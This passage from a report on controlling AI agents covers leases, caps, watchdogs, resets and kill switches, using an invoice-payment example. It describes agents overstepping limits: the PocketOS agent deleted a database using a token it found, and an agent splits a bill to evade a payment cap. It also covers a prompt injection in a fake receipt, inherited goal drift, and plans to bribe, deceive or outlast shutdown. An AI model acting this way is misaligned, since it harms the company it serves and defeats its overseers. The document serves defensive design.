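Something outside the agent has to enforce each of these limits, because the agent could ignore an instruction to stop after ten minutes. The operating system can enforce the deadline, the bank can enforce the lease, and the payer can keep the count.

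A deadline ends only the process it applies to, so if the agent has started a second process on another machine, that one can still make payments. When a lease expires, it removes the authority to pay, and the bank will refuse both processes. For the same reason, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires that any permission an agent passes to a sub-agent expire no later than the agent's own.

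Leases also depend on clocks. In Gray and Cheriton's system, the workstation checks its lease against its own clock, so a slow clock could let it keep using a file after the lease has expired by the server's clock. The bank can avoid this problem by checking its own clock at every payment order.

If a program renews the lease whenever the agent asks, the permission is permanent in practice. Each renewal should require a new decision based on whether unpaid invoices remain, whether the total paid matches the approvals, and whether any alert is open. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise calls for continuous validation and automated revocation, but accepts standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse. In the invoice company, a program could renew the lease for small payments to established suppliers, and a clerk could decide whether to renew it for other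 payments.

A shorter lease requires more decisions, and a longer one gives a thief more time to use a stolen login:

| Lease term | Decisions in an eight-hour day | Longest use of a stolen login |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 48 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 30 minutes |
| 2 hours | 4 | 2 hours |

A clerk who has to decide 48 times a day will probably start approving without looking. Lengthening the interval between decisions from 10 to 30 minutes removes 32 decisions a day. Lengthening it further to two hours removes only 12 more and quadruples the exposure.

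Gray and Cheriton similarly found that a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep files consistent to a tenth of its level without leases, and that longer leases reduced it only slightly more. The ten-second figure reflects how often programs read files in the 1980s, so a company has to find its own figure for payments.

### Why clock time is a weak limit

A deadline doesn't limit how much an agent does per minute. The most it can do before the deadline is

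**number of copies × actions per minute × minutes**

Ten copies of the invoice agent that each make six payments a minute can make 600 payments in ten minutes. A faster model would raise this number without anyone touching the deadline. A cap of 20 payments shared by all the copies holds regardless of their speed or number. With the company's limit of $10,000 per payment, the possibilities are:

| Limit | Most payments in ten minutes | Largest possible loss |
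|---|---|---|
| Deadline only, one copy | 60 | $600,000 |
| Deadline only, ten copies | 600 | $6 million |
| Deadline, and a cap of 20 for each of ten copies | 200 | $2 million |
| Deadline, and a shared cap of 20 | 20 | $200,000 |

The payer has to count each payment before sending it. If ten copies read a total of 19 at the same moment and each then sends a payment, the total will reach 29.

A company can limit both time and the number of actions in one lease. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines an agent's lease by the number of protected actions it allows, and notes that a lease could also carry a time limit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that a permission specify the resource, the operation, limits on values, an expiry time, any approval needed and whether the agent may pass the permission on. The invoice agent's lease could therefore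 allow 20 payments of up to $10,000 each until 10:10, from one account to suppliers already on file. The lease could also bar the agent from passing the permission on.

Neither kind of limit prevents harm at the start of a run. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a single command. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that an attack planted in the first tool result succeeded 60% of the time with a cap of three or five turns, and 65% with a cap of seven.

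### A silent agent may only be slow

A watchdog treats silence as a sign of failure, but a silent component may only be slow. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies networks with no upper limit on how long a message or a computing step can take. In such a network, there is no reliable way to tell whether another component has crashed or is just very slow. Monitoring AI agents poses a similar problem, because a model's response time varies with the load on the provider's computers, the amount of reasoning and the tools it is waiting for.

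Chandra and Toueg describe a practical scheme in which every component regularly sends the others a message that it is still running. If the message is late, the others mark that component as possibly crashed. If the message then arrives, they remove the mark and allow that component more time in future.

Longer timeouts reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real failures. Suppose the invoice agent sends a signal every ten seconds for eight hours, which makes 2,880 signals, and 1% of them go missing independently. A watchdog that reacts to every missing signal will raise about 29 false alarms a day. If it waits for three missing signals in a row, it will raise about one every 350 working days, but it will take 30 seconds to notice a crash. In practice, an overloaded network can delay many signals in a row, so one false alarm every 350 days is an optimistic estimate.

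Extending the timeout after each mistake also lets a manipulated agent weaken the watchdog by sending its signals late until the timeout is very long. The company should therefore set a maximum timeout based on the time to harm.

Because some false timeouts are unavoidable, the response to one should cause only a delay. Suppose a paused agent triggers the watchdog's timeout, and the watchdog starts a replacement. When the original agent resumes, both may pay the same invoices. The unique number on each payment order prevents double payment only if both agents give the same invoice the same number.

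A lease solves the problem more reliably. The company stops renewing the silent agent's lease, waits for it to expire, and only then starts the replacement. If the first agent was only slow, the bank refuses its late orders. Chandra and Toueg mention a more drastic solution used in Isis, a toolkit for distributed programs. When Isis wrongly suspected that a component had crashed, it forced that component to crash. Both methods deal with the agent itself, but not with tasks it has set up elsewhere to start when its signal stops.

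### Choosing the limit

Shortening a limit leaves less time for harm but interrupts more good work. The company can use its records to estimate how much a given limit would interrupt. If 99% of successful batches finish within eight minutes and contain at most 18 payments, a ten-minute deadline and a cap of 20 payments will interrupt few of them.

The upper limit depends on how much the company can afford to lose. If it could survive losing $50,000 but not $200,000, a cap of 20 payments is too loose, and it also needs a cap of $50,000 per batch. A clerk could approve larger batches. If too many batches need a clerk, the company has to make each payment less risky, for instance by holding it overnight.

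*ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, based its limits on similar information. It allowed two tool calls more than the minimum needed for each task. It also capped each model reply at 1,024 tokens; 99% of replies in successful runs used 476 or fewer. Records of successful runs can understate what a task needs if a tight cap was already in force, because the cap will have stopped the longest runs before they could succeed. A company should therefore collect its records under a loose limit, preferably on tasks where the agent cannot do harm.

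A limit can also interrupt an agent between two related actions, such as paying an invoice and recording the payment in the company's books. To reduce this risk, the harness could stop assigning new invoices after eight minutes and end the run after ten. *EpiBench* (Dong et al., 2026) similarly gave an agent that ran out of steps one last chance to answer from what it had already found.

Dong and colleagues tested agents on questions that required finding and combining evidence from several research papers. Raising the cap from 5 to 10 tool calls increased the success rate and sharply reduced the number of runs that ended at the limit. Raising it to 15 made little further difference, because the remaining failures had other causes, such as misreading figures.

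An agent that gets stuck can use up even a generous cap without giving an answer. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested agents on 217 questions on which they tended to loop. With a limit of 125 steps, 32 runs ended without an answer, 29 of them because the agent had used up its budget. When the harness warned the agent that its budget was running out, every run ended with an answer.

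Microsoft faced the same choice with the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and its reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, so the system would also clear its context after each session. The company expected little inconvenience, because most people found their answer within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

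Within days, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*). By 25 March, the limits were 20 and 200 (Pureinfotech, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023). The episode shows that a developer can impose a cap quickly, without retraining the model, and that pressure to loosen it starts almost immediately. Microsoft's announcement included no measurement of how much the cap improved the chatbot's replies.

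### Whether the risk of failure builds up evenly

Limits would be easier to set if an agent's risk of failure followed a simple rule. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates each model's *50% horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time people take to do it.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work. Statisticians call this a *constant hazard*. If *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

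**P(success) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)**

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. If the rule held, a company could measure one horizon and calculate the task length for any level of reliability.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, fits the rule poorly. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks.

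Part of the gap could be noise. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes a METR statement that gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon. Even the bottom of that range implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is above the 27-minute figure, but that figure is uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase in the task set from 170 to 228 tasks, which gives tighter estimates.

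Earlier models deviated in the same direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that Ord relied on, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

Ord no longer thinks a constant hazard is the most likely explanation. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk per minute falls as a task continues. The analysis replaces *t*/*T*₅₀ in the formula with (*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*, where *k* is about 0.6 for most models. For Claude Opus 4.5, this would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long.

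The risk of failure across many tasks can fall over time even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, with a half-life of one hour for half of the tasks and ten hours for the other half. Across all tasks, 28% of runs fail in the first hour, but only 7% of the surviving runs fail in the ninth. The risk falls because most runs on the harder tasks have already failed by then, so the surviving runs are mostly on easier tasks.

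*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tries to separate these two effects using METR's records of repeated runs. If two attempts at the same task succeed or fail together more often than chance predicts, tasks of the same length must differ in difficulty. After accounting for these differences, Zhao found no evidence for any model that the risk falls during a task. For five leading models on the original set of tasks, the results suggest it rises.

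The finding of a rising risk is less secure. It depends on the assumptions that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data cannot confirm either assumption. When Zhao used only the tasks in the newer set that METR had timed people doing, no leading model showed a clear rise. These results still don't justify giving an agent more freedom because its first hour went well.

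Horizons are also the wrong unit for a deadline, because they measure how long a task takes a person, not how long it takes the agent. If the invoice agent does an hour of a clerk's work in four minutes, a ten-minute deadline allows it two and a half hours of that work. METR also counts failures to complete a task, most of which do no harm, while an agent can do damage even when it completes the task. The company therefore needs records of its own agent's runs that count harmful actions separately from unfinished batches.

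### Short-lived credentials

Government advice now recommends the equivalent of leases, without using the term. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the advice recommends using short-lived credentials where possible and counting keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything it could damage. Guidance from earlier in the year, also covered by Infosecurity Magazine, recommends giving agents the least access they need for the shortest time, and revoking elevated access once a task is complete.

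If the token the PocketOS agent found had expired once Crane's work on web domains was finished, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. A short-lived token that was still valid would not have prevented the deletion, because it took only nine seconds.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 72 deal with an agent's authority. The works include mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire. Several newer proposals address this gap. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes ending a coding agent's temporary access when the agent finishes the part of the task that needed it, so nobody has to estimate how long the access should last. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) suggests giving an agent a small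 permanent set of permissions and letting it acquire more within limits set by the owner. The extra permissions end when their lease expires, the agent releases them or its budget runs out.

### What experiments have measured

Most experiments on these limits from 2025 and 2026 vary a cap to see how many tasks an agent completes, and few measure how much harm the limits prevent. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) also measured safety. One model's success rate on airline tasks fell by 4 to 11% with a cap of 15 turns. But the rate of success without unsafe shortcuts stayed near zero as the cap varied from 10 to 80 turns, so in this experiment the cap affected how much work the agents finished but not how safely they did it.

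The evidence for leases is slightly more direct. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts every permission that an agent holds at a step that doesn't need it. In a task with three steps (reading a file, changing a setting and sending a message), an agent that holds all three permissions throughout has two unnecessary ones at each step, for a total of six. If it receives each permission when needed but never loses it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2, or three. If each permission expires after its step, the total is zero. Across 12 simulated tasks, the averages under these three policies were 26, 13 and 0. These figures follow from the paper's definitions of the policies, so they illustrate the measure and do not test an agent's behaviour.

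Yu and colleagues then ran a small language model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mail system. After the agent had sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt with instructions to send another to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send mail, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The agent completed its assigned work in all 24 runs, half of which contained no attack.

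This is only one workflow with one small model, and the attack arrived after the agent had finished sending mail. An instruction planted earlier would have reached the agent while its permission to send mail was still valid. Yu and colleagues also told the system in advance which permission each step required. The invoice company can do the same because every batch follows the same steps, but an office assistant handles open-ended requests, so someone would have to work out when to end each permission.

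## Replacing and resetting components on a schedule

When a lease expires, the agent loses a permission but keeps everything it has read and written, including its mistakes and any instructions an attacker has planted. If someone renews the lease, the agent continues with all of this intact. Rotation is meant to clear this state too, by restarting or replacing the component at set times.

### Restarting a program before it fails

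Programs that run for weeks often deteriorate because they keep memory they no longer need, leave files locked and accumulate small rounding errors. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed stopping such a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it from a clean state. They tried this at AT&T on several systems, including one that collected billing data. A server can restart when its load is lowest. A long calculation can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the work so far, and lose only the work done since.

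A planned restart also causes downtime, so Huang and colleagues worked out thresholds for when it is worthwhile. The answer depends largely on whether the risk of failure grows with running time. A program with a constant 1% chance of crashing each hour is as likely to crash in the hour after a restart as in the hour before, so restarting it every night only adds interruptions. If a memory leak crashes the program after about 100 hours, a nightly restart prevents nearly all of these crashes.

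### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The computer counted the time since start-up in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count into a form with only 24 bits of precision, which made the time wrong by about one part in a million. The longer the battery ran, the larger the error grew and the further it shifted the area where the radar looked for the missile.

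| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the radar was looking in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

A reboot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Rebooting every eight hours would have kept the shift below about 55 metres while taking the battery offline for about 0.3% of the time, though the crew would have had to choose safe moments to do it.

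The Army had the information it needed to set such a schedule. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown that the search area shifted by 20% after eight hours, and officials knew the system would lose its target at a 50% shift. Those figures imply a limit of 20 hours, but nobody did the calculation, because officials assumed crews did not run their batteries that long. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

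Rebooting would have worked because the whole error was in a single value that the reboot reset. It would not have fixed an error stored on a disk that the computer read again at start-up.

### Restoring copies that nobody suspects

An attacker who takes over a computer can make it behave normally until a critical moment, so waiting for signs of trouble is risky. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) describes a system that runs several copies of a service and restores each one on a timer, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. The system was designed to keep the service working despite *Byzantine faults*, in which a faulty copy can do anything, including send false information.

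To tolerate *f* such copies, the system needs at least 3*f* + 1 in total. For example, the invoice company might keep its supplier table on four computers, one of which may be bad. Because the bad one may never answer, the system has to accept an update once three computers have confirmed it, and anyone reading the table later has to rely on three answers too. Any two groups of three share at least two computers. At most one of those is bad, so the reader gets an answer from at least one good computer that has the update. With only three computers, the groups would have two members each and might share only the bad one.

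In general, if at most *f* of *n* copies are bad, any two groups of *n* − *f* copies share at least *n* − 2*f* copies. At least one of the shared copies must be honest if *n* − 3*f* ≥ 1.

Without recovery, the limit of *f* bad copies applies to the system's whole lifetime. An attacker could take over one computer this year and another the next. Castro and Liskov therefore restore the copies in turn:

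1. A watchdog timer, which an attacker cannot alter without physical access, interrupts a copy and starts a small recovery program stored in read-only memory.
2. The recovery program saves the copy's data, checks its software against a stored fingerprint and reboots it with correct code.
3. The copy issues new keys, and the others reject messages that use the old ones, so an attacker who stole them can no longer impersonate it.
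4. The copy compares its data with the others' and replaces any parts that are corrupt or out of date.

The limit then applies only within a *window of vulnerability*, which is twice the interval between key changes plus the longest time a copy stays bad. If keys change every 15 seconds and a bad copy recovers within five minutes, the window is five and a half minutes. Their earlier paper, *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, reports that windows of 2 to 10 minutes had little effect on response times.

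To see how much the schedule matters, take four copies that each have a 1% chance per hour of going bad, and assume for simplicity that the company restores all four at the same moment. If *p* is the chance that a copy goes bad between restorations, the chance that at least two are bad is

**1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³**

With daily restoration, *p* is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%, and the formula gives about 20%. The table shows the chance that the system exceeds its limit at some point during a day.

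| Time between restorations | Independent failures | A tenth of failures hit all four copies |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20% | 19% |
| 6 hours | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| 1 hour | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| 10 minutes | 0.24% | 2.6% |

Restoring the copies more often soon stops helping if one cause, such as a flaw in their common software, can compromise all four at once. In the last column, shared failures alone account for 2.4% a day on any schedule. Castro and Liskov suggest running different software on different copies, or generating a new variant at each recovery so that an attacker has only a short time to break it.

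Their method also requires that copies given the same requests in the same order produce the same results, but language models often answer the same question differently. *Additional Safety Mechanisms*, part of a proposed framework for delegating work to AI, nevertheless applies the 3*f* + 1 rule to AI components that coordinate others. The rule is better suited to records such as the supplier table or the list of approved payments, because software can easily check whether two copies match.

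### The proposal to rotate AI components

Applied to AI, rotation could have a further purpose, which is to keep any one instance of a model from carrying a long plan through. The most ambitious version of the proposal combines four measures:

- clear the *context*, meaning the text that the model is working from;
- swap modules, such as small sets of added parameters that adapt a model to one kind of task;
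- reload the model's weights from a trusted copy, or retrain some of them;
- hand the half-finished project to a fresh instance.

Regularly replacing a model with a fresh instance may disrupt plans that depend on other people's replies. For example, a model trying to bribe an employee of another company would have to make an offer, wait, and then respond to a counter-offer. If a fresh instance has taken over by the time the reply comes, it may not know what the reply is about. Organisations that do secret research take a similar precaution when they let each researcher see only part of a project.

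*Coordinator Constraints*, from the same framework, proposes that a component that assigns work to others should retain no memory between tasks except simple statistics such as success rates. Otherwise it might learn from a failed attempt at deception and try a different approach next time.

These are design arguments, without experiments to support them. They do not establish whether a model with a harmful goal would fail for lack of memory, how often it would need to be reset, or how much useful work each reset would lose.

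The four measures also differ in what they can change. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed while it runs, so reloading them brings back the same model with the same flaws. Reloading helps only if someone has tampered with the running copy. Retraining produces a different model, but it is expensive, the company has to test the new model, and similar training data may reproduce the flaw. For most companies, rotation will therefore mean clearing the context and handing over the work.

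### Whether a fresh context improves reliability

Agents often get worse as their context fills up. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent in this state retries approaches it has already recorded as failures, forgets which files it has read, and gives shorter and less coherent answers. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, cites research in which web agents completed 40 to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history, although the relevant information was still in the context.

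Safety behaviour can also change as an agent's context grows. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) describes adding padding text to agents' contexts. Some agents with million-token limits already performed much worse at 100,000 tokens, and one model's refusal rate rose sharply as it neared its limit. If a company tests only in short sessions whether its agent refuses harmful requests, the result may therefore be misleading.

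A long context is not the whole problem, so regular resets are not an easy remedy. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on tasks such as tracking several account balances through a series of transactions. In one condition, the model received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In another, it received the same instructions but only a shortened history and a carried-over state. Shortening the history made performance decline more steeply as tasks grew longer. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about half, compared with about 36% with the full history.

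*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model worked correctly for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, because it no longer saw and built on its earlier errors. But each step of that task depended only on the current state, so the model lost nothing it needed.

The two results are compatible if a reset helps when the new context contains everything the next step requires, and hurts when the discarded text held something useful. The million-step puzzle in Meyerson and colleagues' experiment met the first condition because the software supplied the exact position of the disks at every move. Copying fields from a series of invoices also meets it. Investigating a dispute with a supplier probably does not, because a remark in an old email may matter later.

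Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This decline could be the ageing that justifies a restart, but part of it may be early mistakes carried forward, since agents rarely recovered from their first error, which typically came about a third of the way through. If a balance is already wrong, a fresh instance that inherits it will also get the next one wrong, so someone has to check the balance before handing it over.

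Mittal's evidence has clear weaknesses. The tasks were artificial, and most of the models were old by 2026. Mittal also writes that eight of the nine models solved the shortest tool-using task almost perfectly, but the paper's table shows seven. The warning against cutting context blindly still seems sound, because it matches the advice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* to summarise finished work or write results to files before discarding the history.

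### What the replacement inherits

Summaries and files make resets practical, but they can also carry problems past a reset. An agent with *persistent memory* keeps notes or records between sessions and reads them when it starts. If a forged invoice has led the agent to write "this supplier's new account is verified" in its notes, the next instance will read that sentence as its own conclusion. The original invoice may be gone by then, which makes the error harder to trace.

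*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one model takes over from another. The models managed a simulated investment fund and were told to maximise profit, while messages and news pressed them to reduce emissions instead. *Goal drift* is an agent's movement away from the goal it was given, which here was roughly the share of money in the wrong stocks. An earlier study, *Technical Report* (2025), found that every agent it tested drifted, and that agents drifted more after spending longer on an intermediate goal. Most of the newer models in the 2026 study showed practically no drift over 30 steps when they managed the fund from the start.

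Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue from the history of GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally adopted the drift and increased it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode usually identified the right goal but struggled to move the money back. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 did.

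This is a demanding test of rotation because it replaced the model with a different and usually better one, and the problem often persisted in the text. Giving the new instance clear instructions may not be enough either. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in a model's instructions but left its history in place, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. These results come from simulations with ten runs per condition, and a repeat in a simulated emergency room showed that the effect depended heavily on the setting. Even so, they are a good reason to give the new instance the current state of the work, such as the list of investments, instead of the transcript.

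Some plans can continue through resets even if the agent leaves no notes. For example, daily resets would not stop the agent that splits a $27,000 bill to stay under the payment limit. It pays $9,000 on Monday. On Tuesday a fresh instance sees an overdue balance of $18,000, also decides to split it, and pays another $9,000. A third instance pays the rest on Wednesday. No instance knows what the others intended, but the unpaid balance shows how much is left, and identical models are likely to make the same choice in the same situation. A weekly limit on payments to each supplier would prevent this.

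Resets can also give an attacker more attempts. If a forged invoice stays in the mailbox and has a 10% chance of fooling each new instance, independently of the others, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 mornings. An agent that remembered rejecting the invoice might do better. The company can get the same benefit without giving the agent a memory if an ordinary program moves rejected invoices to a folder the agent cannot open.

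### Reliability and deliberate misbehaviour

The experiments on context length measured whether agents completed their tasks, and Menon and colleagues measured whether agents stuck to a goal under pressure. Neither result shows that rotation would stop a model deliberately working towards a harmful goal. Whether a plan can survive a change of instance is a separate question from whether errors build up, as they did in the Patriot system.

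Better reliability could also make deliberate misbehaviour easier. Menon and colleagues point out that the risk from deception is currently limited because models can't pursue a goal steadily over long contexts. A reset that keeps an agent focused on paying invoices would also keep it focused on a harmful goal if that goal came from its training, because every fresh copy would have the same goal.

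The case for rotation is strongest when a plan needs information found only in the old context, such as a password the agent came across or a private arrangement with another agent. A reset destroys that information if the agent has had no chance to store it elsewhere. The case is weak when any new instance could work out the plan for itself, or when the plan finishes before the next reset (the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds).

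Researchers could test resets directly by giving an agent a harmful goal that takes many steps, then comparing how often it succeeds without resets, with resets that keep its notes, and with resets that clear everything. They would also have to measure how much legitimate work the agent completed in each case, since a reset that stops all long projects would stop harmful ones too.

### What to clear, check and keep

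Castro and Liskov's procedure is a useful model because it treats each kind of stored information separately. For the invoice company, a nightly reset might look like this:

| Item | At the reset | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Clear | It may contain errors, drift or planted instructions |
| Agent's notes and summaries | Clear, or reduce to fixed fields that a program can check | Free text can carry instructions to the next instance |
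| Temporary files, running processes and scheduled tasks | Clear | They could continue the old agent's work |
| Logins and keys | Replace | The old agent or a thief may have copied them |
| Instructions, program code and model weights | Compare with a stored fingerprint and reload | Someone may have changed them |
| Half-finished batch | Check against the bank's log and the purchase orders | A wrong amount would pass to the next instance |
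| Supplier table and payment log | Keep where the agent cannot edit them | The new instance needs records it can trust |
| Rejected invoices | Keep out of the agent's reach | Each fresh instance would otherwise read them again |

A program outside the agent has to carry out the reset, because an agent that prepares its own handover controls what information its successor receives. Before the reset, the program should finish or cancel any payment in progress to avoid paying twice.

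The working time lost to restarts depends on how long a new instance takes to get started. If it needs three minutes to load the day's invoices and records, restarting every 30 minutes uses 10% of the working time, every two hours 2.5%, and once in an eight-hour day 0.6%. Restarting also loses knowledge, which is harder to measure. An agent may have learned during the day that one supplier writes 1.200 for twelve hundred, and its replacement could read the same figure as $1.20. A clerk can preserve such a fact by adding a number format to the supplier table. This takes some effort for each fact, but it ensures that a person has reviewed whatever is passed to the next instance.

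## Building a shutdown that does not need the AI's cooperation

If the agent starts paying a fraudster at ten in the morning, a nightly reset comes too late. The company needs a forced shutdown that works even if the agent ignores every message telling it to stop. Standards for industrial machinery are a useful starting point, because a machine such as a saw also needs a shutdown that does not depend on it following instructions.

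### Three ways to stop a machine

ISO 13850, the main international standard for emergency stops, applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that a single human action must trigger the stop. The standards class emergency stops as a "complementary protective measure" because they do not keep people away from the hazard. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes the emergency stop as a backup that must be available wherever someone might need it.

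A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers how the machine comes to rest. It defines three *stop categories*:

- Category 0 immediately removes power from the actuators, the motors and other parts that move the machine.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop. It is usually the fastest to start but can create a new danger, such as a raised tool falling when its motor loses power. Category 2 leaves the power on, which suits machines that need it to stay safe but exposes people nearby to any hazard the power can cause. *Stop Categories* reports that ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 therefore prohibit category 2 for emergency stops, although a Canadian standard allows it.

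The same three choices exist for the invoice agent:

| Category | What happens to the invoice agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The bank blocks the payer's login in the middle of a batch | A payment may have gone out without an entry in the books |
| 1 | The payer finishes the payment in progress, accepts no more, then loses its login | The payment in progress may be the fraudulent one |
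| 2 | The agent pauses but keeps its login, tools and memory | Anything that resumes the agent restores its full access |

Category 0 is better for suspected fraud, and category 1 is better for an ordinary fault such as a crashed reader. Category 2 is fine for a pause over lunch. Many "pause" buttons in software are category 2 stops, so a company should not count a pause button as its kill switch.

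A Category 0 stop cuts power to the actuators, but the computer that controls them can stay on. An agent's actuators are its tools and logins. The company can take away the bank login first and leave the model running for a while, which also preserves its memory for investigators. Leaving it running is safe only if the agent has no other tools that can do damage.

A category 1 stop also needs a component that brings the work to a controlled halt. If the agent decides when it has finished, the stop depends on its cooperation. In the invoice system, the payer can handle the halt because it is ordinary code, and a timer should cut the payer's login after five seconds whether or not it has finished.

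### Where to cut

To act, an agent usually needs a running process, tools, logins, a network connection, a model that produces its next step, and a machine to run on. An operator can remove any of these, but each cut leaves something behind:

| Stopping point | What the operator does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Ends the harness program | Programs the agent started, work it delegated, copies on other machines |
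| Tool access | Makes the harness refuse every tool call | Scripts already running outside the harness |
| Credentials | Cancels the agent's logins and keys | Orders the bank has already accepted, and any login missing from the list |
| Network | Disconnects the agent's machine | Damage to files on that machine, and tasks running elsewhere |
| Model inference | Blocks requests to the model | Scripts that need no further decisions, and agents that can switch to another model |
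| Machine | Turns it off | Anything on other machines, and tasks set to start when it comes back on |

Britain's NCSC said in its interim advice of August 2026 that it wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The agency warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that operators may also need to quickly restrict network access and interrupt the connection between the agent and the infrastructure running its model.

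Blocking inference and disconnecting the machine stop different things. Suppose the agent has written a script to pay the 14 invoices left in a batch. The script needs no more output from the model, so blocking inference doesn't stop it, but disconnecting the machine does. Now suppose the agent has started a second agent on a rented server. Disconnecting the company's network leaves the second agent running, but if that agent uses the company's account with the model provider, closing the account prevents it from deciding on another step.

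Cutting the network and shutting off the model do not stop a finished script on a rented server that has a valid bank login. The bank has to cancel the login, so a complete kill switch must cut off at least the network, the model and the credentials.

Designers can make these cuts easier in advance. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends running the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model separately where possible. Turner says organisations can also use a proxy, an intermediary program that adds the password to each request without showing it to the agent. The agent then cannot pass the password to a script, and the operator can cut all the agent's access by closing the proxy.

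Different organisations control the stopping points. The bank controls the login, a cloud company may own the machine, and an AI company usually runs the model. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut down AI that comes built into a product. The invoice company should settle this in its contracts, because phoning three suppliers to stop the AI will take far longer than the seconds an instant transfer needs.

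The rule that one human action must start an emergency stop is useful here. A clerk should be able to press one button to make a program send all the commands.

The agent must not be able to reach the shutdown program. The program needs its own account and machine, and also a separate network connection, because cutting a shared one could block the remaining shutdown commands. The program can also fail, but if the agent's permissions are short leases that only the program can renew, the agent will lose its access a few minutes after the program stops working, without any command.

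### Shutting down in the right order

Stopping an agent can set off further activity. For example, the agent might have arranged for a script to resend all unpaid invoices if it goes silent for an hour. Nobody needs to have meant any harm, because the script would be a sensible precaution against crashes. Lu's designs for testing AI agents include a procedure for such cases, called *coordinated shutdown*:

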